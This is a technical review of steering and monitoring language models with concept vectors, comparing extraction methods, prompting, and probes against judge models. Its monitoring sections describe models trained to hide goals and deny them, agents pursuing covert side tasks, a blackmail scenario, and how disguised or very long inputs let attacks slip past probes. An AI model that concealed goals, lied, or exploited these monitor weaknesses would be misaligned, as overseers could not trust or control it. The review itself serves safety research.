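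The test also needs a baseline. An unsteered chatbot may already sound cheerful when asked how it feels today, so part of a high score for a cheerful mood would come from the model, not the vector. This matters less for fears, since few models would mention buttons unprompted. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare tokens, labels and extractors with one another, which partly avoids the problem because the baseline is the same for all of them, but they don't report how the unsteered model scores.

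### Are newer and larger models easier to steer?

"We observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable," the team writes in the *Science* paper, as quoted by UC San Diego. The comparison used three Llama models. The table shows their success rates alongside those from later methods of extracting vectors. The rates for the two large models come from ScienceBlog, and the rate for the small one, under the same settings, comes from Davarmanesh and colleagues.

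| Extraction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper's settings | 49.3% | about 63% | about 80% |
| Tokens chosen by attention, yes-or-no labels | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Tokens chosen by attention, soft labels | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| The same with 1,200 prompts instead of 400 | not reported | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The first row supports the claim. In the second row, the older of the two large models does best, and in the third, the small model does better than both large models. The small model evidently had directions for most of these concepts, but the original recipe did not find them.

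Choosing tokens by attention raised the small model's score by 29 points and the older large model's by about 20, but lowered Llama 3.3's by about five. These results are consistent with a narrower claim than the team's, that reading the activation at a poor token does less harm in newer and larger models. That would be useful to know, but it is little evidence of how well the models can be steered at their best.

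It would also be rash to conclude that small models are easier to steer, because the small model was tested over a wider range of coefficients. With yes-or-no labels, its six coefficients ran from 0.55 to 0.80, while those for the large models ran only from 0.40 to 0.45. If the best coefficient for some concept on a large model was 0.5, the test would have missed it. In the runs that compared 400 prompts with 1,200 on the large models, the researchers also rescaled the activations before fitting the predictor.

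Three models make a very small sample. Only the two versions of Llama 3.1 differ in size alone, and only the two 70-billion-parameter models differ in age alone. Model family may matter as much as size or age. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) tested a different technique, which trains special input tokens to stand for behaviours. On combinations of two behaviours that were absent from training, these tokens scored 76.9% on Qwen3-8B but 39.5% on Llama3-8B, a model of the same size. Written instructions scored 40.2% on Llama3-8B.

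### Translating programs

Programs leave less room for vagueness than answers to questions about fears, since anyone can run them. In the first version of the paper, the team gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B Python solutions to programming exercises and asked the models to rewrite them differently while keeping the same function. The prompt did not mention JavaScript, so any switch to JavaScript had to come from the steering vector.

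A script first checked the language of each result by counting strings typical of each language, such as "elif" for Python and "console.log(" for JavaScript. Any program without a majority of JavaScript strings counted as a failed translation. GPT-4o then rated the rest from 1 to 5. RFM had the best ratings overall, and linear and logistic regression also beat difference in means and PCA, which produced no valid translations.

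The team then ran 15 randomly chosen programs that GPT-4o had rated 5 out of 5. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the last did so after the researchers deleted an extra curly brace. This is much better evidence than the judge's opinion on whether a response expressed a fear. But the sample is small, and with 14 successes out of 15, the true share of top-rated programs that work could plausibly be as low as 70%. The team also ran only top-rated programs, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o gave lower ratings to programs that worked.

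All five extractors received similar ratings on translation between human languages, perhaps partly because the judge was lenient. It was instructed not to penalise awkward or excessive wording, and a translation only had to keep the original meaning to earn the top mark of 4. A stricter test might have revealed differences between the extractors, as the JavaScript test did.

These results do not show that steering works better than prompting. The five methods in the JavaScript comparison did not include a prompt that simply requests JavaScript. The revised paper does compare steering with prompting on translation from Python to C++, and steering did better. UC San Diego describes that task as narrow and precise, and quotes the team's view that "the models know more than they express in responses".

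That may be right, but the number of attempts could also explain some of the advantage. In the JavaScript experiment, the team tried five coefficients on Llama and six on Gemma and used the best. If it did something similar for C++, a fair comparison would use the best of five or six differently worded prompts. Steering may also help on long programs because it adds the vector again at every token, which may stop the model from switching back to Python halfway through.

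### The two Newtons

The experiment with Isaac and Cam Newton tests whether a vector can pick out one person. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B questions while steering it towards one man or the other. For each extractor, they tried steering every block and steering all but the last five.

When asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments and steered towards Isaac with the RFM vector, the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician and credited him with the *Principia*. When asked whether Newton was born in America and steered towards Cam, it correctly answered that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. With the PCA vector, the model placed Isaac Newton's birthplace, Woolsthorpe, in Massachusetts. With the linear regression vector, its answer was about a nonexistent football player called Dwayne "The Rock" Newton.

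One of the RFM answers put Isaac Newton's birth in 1646, three years late. The unsteered model also made mistakes, such as giving Cam Newton 15 seasons in the National Football League instead of 11, so some of the errors probably reflect an 8-billion-parameter model's limited knowledge of football. The main comparison has only three questions, so its evidence is anecdotal.

Typing the first name is enough to get the right Newton, so no vector is needed for this. More interestingly, steering could override a first name already in the prompt.

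### AXBENCH

In January 2025, shortly before the first version of the paper appeared, Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The steering methods that need labelled examples learned from 144 per concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before each request.

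The requests came from a general collection of instructions for chatbots. The model therefore had to work the concept into an answer about something else, which is harder than naming a fear when somebody asks for one. A judge model gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the request ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

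$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

The score is 0 if any mark is 0. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the request is for a cake recipe. A fluent passage praising the bridge, with no recipe, might get marks of 2, 0 and 2, for a score of 0. A good recipe that mentions the bridge in passing might get 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. Under the yes-or-no marking in the 512-concept test, the passage about the bridge could easily do better than the recipe.

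Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, averaging 0.894. Difference in means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues devised themselves, was the best steering method, at 0.543. It trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the desired answers more probable. On the smaller model, applied at the earlier of two blocks, it came close to prompting, scoring 0.633 against 0.698.

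The average score for prompting rose with model size, from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model. Difference in means stayed at 0.24, and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Larger models tend to follow written instructions better, so prompting's advantage may grow even if larger models are also easier to steer.

*AXBENCH* did not test RFM, so its results don't show how RFM would have scored. Prompting scored almost four times as much there as difference in means. In the 512-concept test with yes-or-no labels, RFM's average lead over difference in means ranged from zero to about 12 points, depending on which token both methods used. RFM would need a far bigger lead than that to match prompting on *AXBENCH*.

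*AXBENCH* may have understated how well steering works. Its concepts came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues concede that these labels often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Fan and colleagues later found that surface features are the hardest kind to steer. *AXBENCH* also applied each vector at only one block, while Beaglehole and colleagues usually steered all the blocks. Its version of difference in means averages over all the tokens in a text, although the method is very sensitive to the choice of token.

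### Comparisons since then

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compares many of the same methods on 50 concepts. The table shows its overall gains next to the *AXBENCH* scores. The two scales differ, so only the order of methods within each column is meaningful.

| Method | Wu and colleagues, average score | *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR, a newer steering method | not tested | 1.18 |
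| Written prompt | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Simpler written prompt | not tested | 0.98 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.13 | 0.11 |

After 21 months the order has hardly changed, except that a steering method now comes first. A-PSR leads because it expresses the concept more strongly, with a gain of 1.41 on that measure against 1.08 for the prompt. It also weakened the model's ability to follow the rest of the request more than the prompt did, with a loss of 0.20 against 0.04, so someone who cares more about the request than the concept might still choose the prompt. A-PSR kept its lead on out-of-distribution tests, which use a different kind of material, by 1.13 to 0.98.

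The two prompts in this study also gave different results. The simpler one made the model express the concept even more strongly than A-PSR did, at 1.45, but it caused the larger loss in following requests, at 0.51. Whether steering beats prompting therefore depends on how much effort went into the prompt.

Two smaller projects also found that prompting worked better than steering. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude using Llama 3.1 8B and the Eiffel Tower. Careful tuning of the sparse-autoencoder features gave better results than expected from *AXBENCH*, but a plain system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) still did better. A forum post, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that picks features automatically, on ten goals with 30 prompts each. Prompting was the best method overall. Auto Steer alone changed the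 behaviour less than intended and still lowered coherence by about 0.6 points.

In the same test, combining a prompt with Auto Steer changed the model's behaviour the most, though it again made the output less coherent. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* also got its best results by combining its learned tokens with written instructions. On Llama3-8B, the combination brought a gain of 12.7% when the model had to show three behaviours at once. Steering may therefore be more practical as an addition to a good prompt than as a replacement for one.

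### Which tasks suit a vector

Steering is still easiest to justify over a prompt for narrow tasks with checkable results, such as the C++ translations. Steering also makes it easy to adjust strength by degrees, as with the star ratings, whereas a prompt like "be slightly more negative" is vague. Moods are easy to steer too, but a prompt would probably work just as well for most of them.

Prompts do better than steering when the model has to include something specific and still answer the request properly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found that steering gets steadily weaker as the goal becomes more specific. A prompt can spell out details that are missing from a vector that has captured only "fear" or "a love of some city". Good extraction narrows the gap between steering and prompting, as the later results for fears and places show.

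No ranking of methods is likely to hold for every model and behaviour. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Studies that each try a few combinations would therefore disagree even if they all measured success the same way.

Davarmanesh and colleagues do not compare steering with the prompts used to extract the vectors, though this would be simple for most of the 512 concepts. The vector for fear of marriage, for example, comes from activations produced by the sentence "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". That sentence is itself a prompt, and it must work to some extent, or there would be nothing to extract. Putting it before the five test questions, without steering, would show how much of its effect the vector preserves. Bas and Novak made a similar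 comparison for public figures, and the prompt worked much better, but their vectors were probably poor. The sentiment vector from customer reviews differs because it came from thousands of small judgements by shoppers, not from an instruction that someone could have typed instead.

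## Using concept vectors to monitor a model

Monitoring uses the same concept vectors as steering, but it reads the activations without changing them. Beaglehole and colleagues devoted much of the first version of their paper to monitoring, and all their detection results below come from that version.

### From many blocks to one score

The program takes the activation of the text's last token after every block. It projects each activation on that block's concept vector and joins the projections into one list. A final predictor $F$ turns the list into a score:

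$$b = \big(c_1^\top a_1,\; c_2^\top a_2,\; \dots,\; c_L^\top a_L\big), \qquad \text{score} = F(b)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the last token's activation after block $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the concept vector for that block.

Suppose a model has three blocks, each block's activations have two numbers, and the concept is poetic English. The concept vectors for the three blocks are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A poem produces the activations (3, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 4), so its list of projections is (2.6, 2, 4). If $F$ is a linear regression with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 and a constant of −0.6, the poem scores 0.26 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.66. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the program reports poetic English. A cake recipe with the list (2.6, 0.5, 4) scores 0.21, which is below the threshold. A detector that used only the first block or only the third could not tell the two texts apart, because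 their projections in those blocks are the same.

The team trained the final predictor on examples that were not used to train the block predictors. A block predictor can fit its own training prompts almost perfectly, so every block would look reliable on those prompts, and the final predictor could not learn which blocks were more reliable.

With two eigenvectors per block instead of one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gives 64 numbers, compared with 131,072 in its 32 activations. The final predictor can be another RFM or an ordinary regression.

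### Seven tests against GPT-4o

Four of the seven tests concern hallucinations. In the main HaluEval test, the detector judges whether the answer to a question is correct. A second HaluEval test applies the same vectors to general requests to a chatbot. In FAVA, the detector judges whether a passage contains at least one hallucination. HaluEval-Wild contains only users' queries, which the detector sorts into six types that tend to provoke hallucinations. The other three tests cover harmful requests to AI agents (AgentHarm), toxic messages (ToxicChat) and false statements (TruthGen).

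Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If 7 of 100 messages are toxic, a detector that never flags anything is 93% accurate. The team therefore also reports F1, the measure that Fan and colleagues used for SteerBoost. With precision $P$ as the share of flagged messages that are toxic, and recall $R$ as the share of toxic messages that the detector flags, the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

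The detector that never flags anything has an F1 of 0. One that flags eight messages, including five of the seven toxic ones, has a precision of 5/8 and a recall of 5/7, so its F1 is 0.67. On ToxicChat with Llama 3.1 8B, the method of Zou and colleagues was 92.6% accurate, but its F1 was only 0.16.

F1 can also be misleading. The same method scored 0.667 on AgentHarm, but its accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples are positive.

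The table gives F1 scores for detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as a judge model for comparison. "All blocks" means the same method computes the vectors and makes the final prediction.

| Detector | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best block | 0.917 | 0.669 | 0.614 | 0.674 | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
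| Linear regression, best block | 0.922 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.651 | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic regression, best block | 0.927 | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.658 | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RFM, all blocks | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.628 | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| Linear regression, all blocks | 0.931 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 0.619 | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.884 |
| Logistic regression, all blocks | 0.934 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 0.650 | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.874 |
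| GPT-4o as judge | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.404 | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Among the benchmarks with large test sets, RFM's lead over GPT-4o was largest on HaluEval's questions, where RFM over all blocks was 93.8% accurate and GPT-4o was 65.2% accurate. Logistic regression over all blocks reached 93.5%, so nearly all of this lead comes from using activations and labelled examples rather than from RFM itself.

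On FAVA, the RFM detector was 68.4% accurate and GPT-4o was 66.9% accurate, with error margins of three to four points. GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 score. HaluEval-Wild has only 50 test queries per split, so each query counts for two percentage points. Averaging over 20 random splits helps, but the error margins are still five points or more.

Llama 3.3 70B gave better detectors on the last three tests. On ToxicChat, the best detector used only linear regression and scored 0.754, just ahead of RFM at 0.751. A classifier other researchers built for the benchmark scored 0.772. On TruthGen, RFM at the best block scored 0.909 and GPT-4o scored 0.899, a difference again within the error. Earlier GPT models generated many of the TruthGen statements, which may have helped GPT-4o.

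GPT-4o's result on AgentHarm is hard to believe as a measure of its ability. It was 53% accurate, and if about half the requests were harmful, an F1 of 0.127 means it recognised about 7% of the harmful ones. Its prompt was a one-line question about whether a query would be harmful for an agent to execute. It was given no examples, whereas the detectors learned from labelled examples of each task, in some cases thousands. A judge with clear instructions and a few examples would surely do better.

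Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. GPT-4o has identical results on both HaluEval tests, down to the error margins, although the test items differ. On HaluEval-Wild, two pairs of different detectors also share identical results and error margins. Gemma as its own judge has an accuracy of 51.9% and an F1 of 0.887 on TruthGen, but F1 cannot exceed 0.69 at that accuracy.

### What the extra blocks add, and what RFM adds

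Combining blocks seems to help a little on average, and it helps most when the detector at a single block is poor. Going from the best block to all blocks raises the average score over the table's seven tests from 0.730 to 0.750 for linear regression, from 0.734 to 0.746 for RFM and from 0.587 to 0.693 for logistic regression. But on HaluEval-Wild, all three methods did better with one block.

RFM and linear regression score almost the same, both at the best block and over all blocks. Using RFM for the vectors and linear regression for the final prediction gives a similar average, 0.754. Logistic regression scores much lower, but the team ran it with a software library's default settings and tuned the other two methods.

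The paper emphasises that RFM was part of the winning detector on every hallucination benchmark for Llama. This is partly because four of the eight detectors the team built from its own components included RFM, while only two relied on linear regression alone. RFM's theoretical advantage in detection is clearest on AgentHarm with Llama 3.3 70B, where, using only the best block, RFM scored 0.850 and linear regression scored 0.669. Linear regression reached 0.825 when it used all the blocks, so combining many blocks can apparently make up for much of what a linear detector misses at one.

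### Clues in the wording

HaluEval has a more serious problem. People wrote its correct answers, and a language model wrote the false ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and that choosing the shorter of two answers gives the right one 95.9% of the time. A classifier that used only an answer's word count, and no model activations, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.966. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

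*PARALLAX* (2026) found much the same, and a detector that used only the text scored 0.98. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that judging answers by length alone often works as well as more sophisticated hallucination detectors, and that the false answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer.

The 93.8% may therefore measure how well activations reflect length and style. GPT-4o had to judge whether answers were factual without any examples from which to learn that long answers in this benchmark are usually false. Beaglehole and colleagues take their results as further evidence that models "know more than they tell", but HaluEval is poor evidence for that, even though it gives the most impressive numbers. The general HaluEval test is somewhat better evidence because the vectors come from a different kind of text, and RFM's lead over GPT-4o is much smaller on that test.

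### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judge models have improved a great deal since. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares probes with Gemini 2.5 models on a harder problem, recognising requests for help with cyberattacks among ordinary programming and security questions. The probes used activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite when these models were used as judges.

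A good probe performed nearly as well as the judges, though it did not beat the best ones. But it needed less than one ten-thousandth of the compute, because the model had already computed the activations that the probe reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reported a similar result. Its probes, trained on artificial conversations, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on real ones, comparable to medium-sized judge models.

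*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported probes that did beat the judges. The researchers, mainly at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, trained the probes on 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents given a hidden side task along with their real one. After each action, the program added a question about whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for. It then filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two.

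On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best judge that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On the BashArena tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Even gaps this small can matter at a strict threshold. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than Kimi K3, an open-weight judge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than the best open-weight judges only because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the study does not settle whether probes beat the strongest judges of 2026.

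These probes also used far more than a few hundred prompts and one vector per block. They kept improving with more training data, up to about 153,000 examples. The best were small networks that combined several layers and many tokens, although simple linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of them on most of the larger models. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) likewise found that probes beat asking the model directly only when there is enough training data.

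Unlike a judge that reads only text, a probe can distinguish a lie from a true statement with the same wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven from an earlier study and one of their own, each trained to pursue its goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, and a probe distinguished such cases with an AUROC of 99.5% in one comparison. Across all eight models, though, the probe's median of 90.8% was no better than the 91.3% from a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies.

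### Long inputs and unfamiliar cases

A detector that works on its benchmark can fail badly on other text. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a short harmful request appeared alongside a large amount of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long prompts.

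Averaging scores over a whole prompt can hide a short attack in a long text. If 50 tokens score 10 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is −0.999, close to the average for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which would be 10 in this example. It missed only 3% of the long attacks. But a long prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm, and one probe that kept the highest scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

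Beaglehole and colleagues' detector uses only the last token, so it does not dilute the signal by averaging across tokens. It relies on attention to bring all the relevant information to that token, and the team did not test it on very long inputs.

Deliberately disguised attacks are even harder to detect. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%.

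A concept such as deception may also be too broad for one detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal probe for deception improved AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The choice of instructions in the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The wording of the two sets of prompts largely defines the concept for detection, as it does for steering.

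It is also easy to mistake a sign of what the prompt describes for a warning about what the model will do. Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can identify a harmful action before the model takes it in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They tried three methods on three families of models and reported three negative results. One method used emotion vectors in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. A high projection on "fear" may only mean that the prompt describes a frightening situation. To predict behaviour, a probe has to distinguish between cases where the situation is the same but the model acts differently.

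### Probes in commercial systems

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a judge. The combined system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the judge. When about 8% of prompts went to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the judge's cost. The margins of error are wide, so the reduction in error is less certain than the saving.

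Anthropic has developed a similar arrangement. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a full system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get information about weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe checks every conversation as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a judge based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with almost equal weight.

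Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the judge, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It cost about a fortieth as much as an earlier design that ran a judge on all traffic. The system works well partly because the probe and the judge tend to share fewer mistakes than two judges do.

The Anthropic study also independently supports using many layers. Its probe joins the complete activations from every layer, and all versions with fewer layers let more attacks through. This takes more compute than joining only projections, but still very little. For Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a judge model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

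A company may want to watch for hundreds of concepts at once. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that each probe must then be small, fast and easy to interpret as well as accurate, and tests its own design with 1,000 probes running together. Storing one vector per block for all 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B would take about 67 million numbers, less than 1% of the model's size, so memory is unlikely to be the obstacle. False alarms are a bigger worry, because if each of 512 probes wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, about 40% of those conversations would set off at least one.

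### Why should one vector do both jobs?

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that a vector that detects a concept can also steer a model towards it. They give the example of translation. English text is trivial to tell from Chinese because the characters differ, but there is no obvious reason why steering along the direction that separates them should turn one into the other.

A made-up example shows how the best direction for detecting a concept could differ from the best direction for steering toward it. Suppose English sentences have activations $(t, 0)$, where $t$ lies between 0 and 100 and depends on the meaning, and the Chinese translation of each sentence is at $(t + 10, 1)$. The second number alone identifies the language, so the best detector is (0, 1). But translating a sentence requires adding (10, 1), which mostly changes the first number. Adding (0, 1) to the English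 sentence at (50, 0) gives (50, 1), which is the Chinese translation of the sentence at (40, 0) instead. The correct steering direction would also be a poor detector, because the first number varies so much within each language.

The prompts may partly explain this. The language vectors came from half-finished translations, so the two sets of activations differ in what the model is about to write. A direction that separates them is therefore more likely to affect the output. The prompts would not explain why the steered answer keeps its meaning.

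Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the best directions are. They computed a whole family of vectors:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, and $\Sigma$ measures how much activations vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a vector that avoids directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, as a good probe should. As $\lambda$ grows, the vector approaches the plain difference in means. In the earlier four-prompt example, the difference in means was (1, 3), and the second number varied a lot within each class, with an average variance of 26.5. Scaled to length 1, the vector is (0.99, 0.11) with $\lambda = 1$ and (0.39, 0.92) with $\lambda = 100$. The latter is close to the difference in means, which is (0.32, 0.95) at the same scale.

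They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To compare the vectors fairly, they set the strength of each so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering vector was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, but for sentiment the best probe steered about as well.

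Other studies found larger gaps between detection and steering. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared probes for human values with the vectors that steer towards those values on Llama 3.1 8B. The projections of one on the other were only 0.01 to 0.09, so they were almost at right angles. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as "Norlandia". The model's activations perfectly separated real names from invented ones, but steering with the difference in means made the model invent more answers. For a simpler behaviour, the formatting of program output, one vector worked for both detection and steering.

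But a large angle between two vectors is weak evidence that the detecting vector cannot steer. Galeone and colleagues built two nearly perfect detectors for invented names, and these were also about 83 degrees apart. With thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two groups. They also found that the angle does not predict how well a behaviour can be steered.

These studies used linear directions, so they don't show where RFM's vectors fall between a good probe and a good steering vector. The penalty $\lambda$ in RFM's regression and the averaging of gradients over all prompts might keep the vector from picking up small quirks that help only with detection. Comparing RFM's vector with Sadeghi and Becker's family at the same level of disturbance would be an easy way to check this.

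A program can use one vector to decide when to steer and another to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with trivia questions, steering the models towards saying that they did not know. When they steered Llama on every question, it said "I don't know" in place of 44% more of the wrong answers it did not repeat consistently, but also in place of 7% of its correct answers. When a probe chose which questions to steer, the loss of correct answers fell to 2% and about two-thirds of the benefit remained. The probe made little difference on Gemma, where steering every question replaced few correct answers.

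## Damage to other abilities, and models that notice or resist

In Sadeghi and Becker's test, steering made Llama lose correct trivia answers, a side effect closely related to the goal of the steering. A vector can also damage abilities unrelated to the concept. For example, a model steered to be funny might get worse at answering chemistry questions.

### Accuracy on unrelated questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage for Goodfire's Auto Steer tool. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that differ between them, and chooses a new value for each. The study used 14 goals, such as "concise" and "emotional", and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The models had to reason in writing before answering.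 GPT-4o-mini graded each response out of five for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Behaviour | Coherence | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | Behaviour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64% | 2.8 | 4.6 | 86% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Prompt | 66% | 3.0 | 4.6 | 87% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 73% | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 53% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 79% | 3.3 | 4.4 |

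Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower on the small model and almost 14 points lower on the large one. Compared with the unsteered models, accuracy fell by about 18 and 12 points. Prompting did not lower accuracy, so asking for humour does not by itself make a model worse at chemistry. Most of the damage probably came from changing the activations, though a prompt worded strongly enough to match Auto Steer's behaviour scores might also have lowered accuracy.

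The damage depended heavily on the goal. On the small model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8%, while "humorous" lowered it to 32.2% and "educational" to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Some of the errors were responses without a properly marked answer, which tended to be incoherent.

Someone who grades only the concept would see all this as success. Coherence grades help somewhat, since the least coherent responses were right 30% to 35% of the time and the most coherent ones 70% to 90%. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was only about 0.3, so a coherence grade cannot replace a test of accuracy.

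### How far this applies to RFM vectors

Auto Steer changes several features at once. Sprejer and colleagues used only its default strength, and they note that a lower one might have preserved more accuracy. RFM steering includes a search for a coefficient, which should avoid the worst damage from steering too strongly, but it usually changes nearly every block, so there are more places where it can do damage. The 20-point loss is a reason to test RFM vectors for side effects, though those effects could be larger or smaller.

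Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *ExpertSteer*. They computed RFM vectors from specialised models, such as one trained for mathematics, and added them to general models after tuning the strength and the number of steered blocks. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 86.8% without steering, 88.4% with these vectors, and 55.2% with contrastive activation addition, a method based on the difference between paired activations.

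So a well-tuned RFM vector need not harm a model, and the choice of vector can matter a great deal. But this vector steered the model towards the skill that the test measured, so we can infer little from it about whether a model steered towards fear of marriage can still do arithmetic. Each vector was also computed from 4,000 examples rather than a few hundred. The average over three mathematics tests rose from 51.4% to 54.9%, and most of that gain came from a multiple-choice test on which the unsteered model scored 25.5%, no better than guessing.

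A proper check steers towards one thing and scores the model on another, which is how Hsu and colleagues set up their test of interference between tasks. The strength should vary too. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models towards moral values, runs MMLU at up to twice the strengths of its main experiments to find where general ability starts to decline. It sets the coefficient at each block as

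$$\varepsilon_\ell = \rho\,\bar r_\ell$$

where $\bar r_\ell$ reflects the typical size of the activations at block $\ell$, and $\rho$ runs from −0.4 to 0.4. If activations have a length of 10 at one block and 50 at another, $\rho = 0.2$ gives shifts of 2 and 10. This makes strengths easier to compare across blocks and models than a single raw coefficient does.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers, as Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), which tried to use steering to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 small models. A model may still give the correct letter the highest probability when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Sprejer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by requiring written reasoning, which may be one reason they found such large losses.

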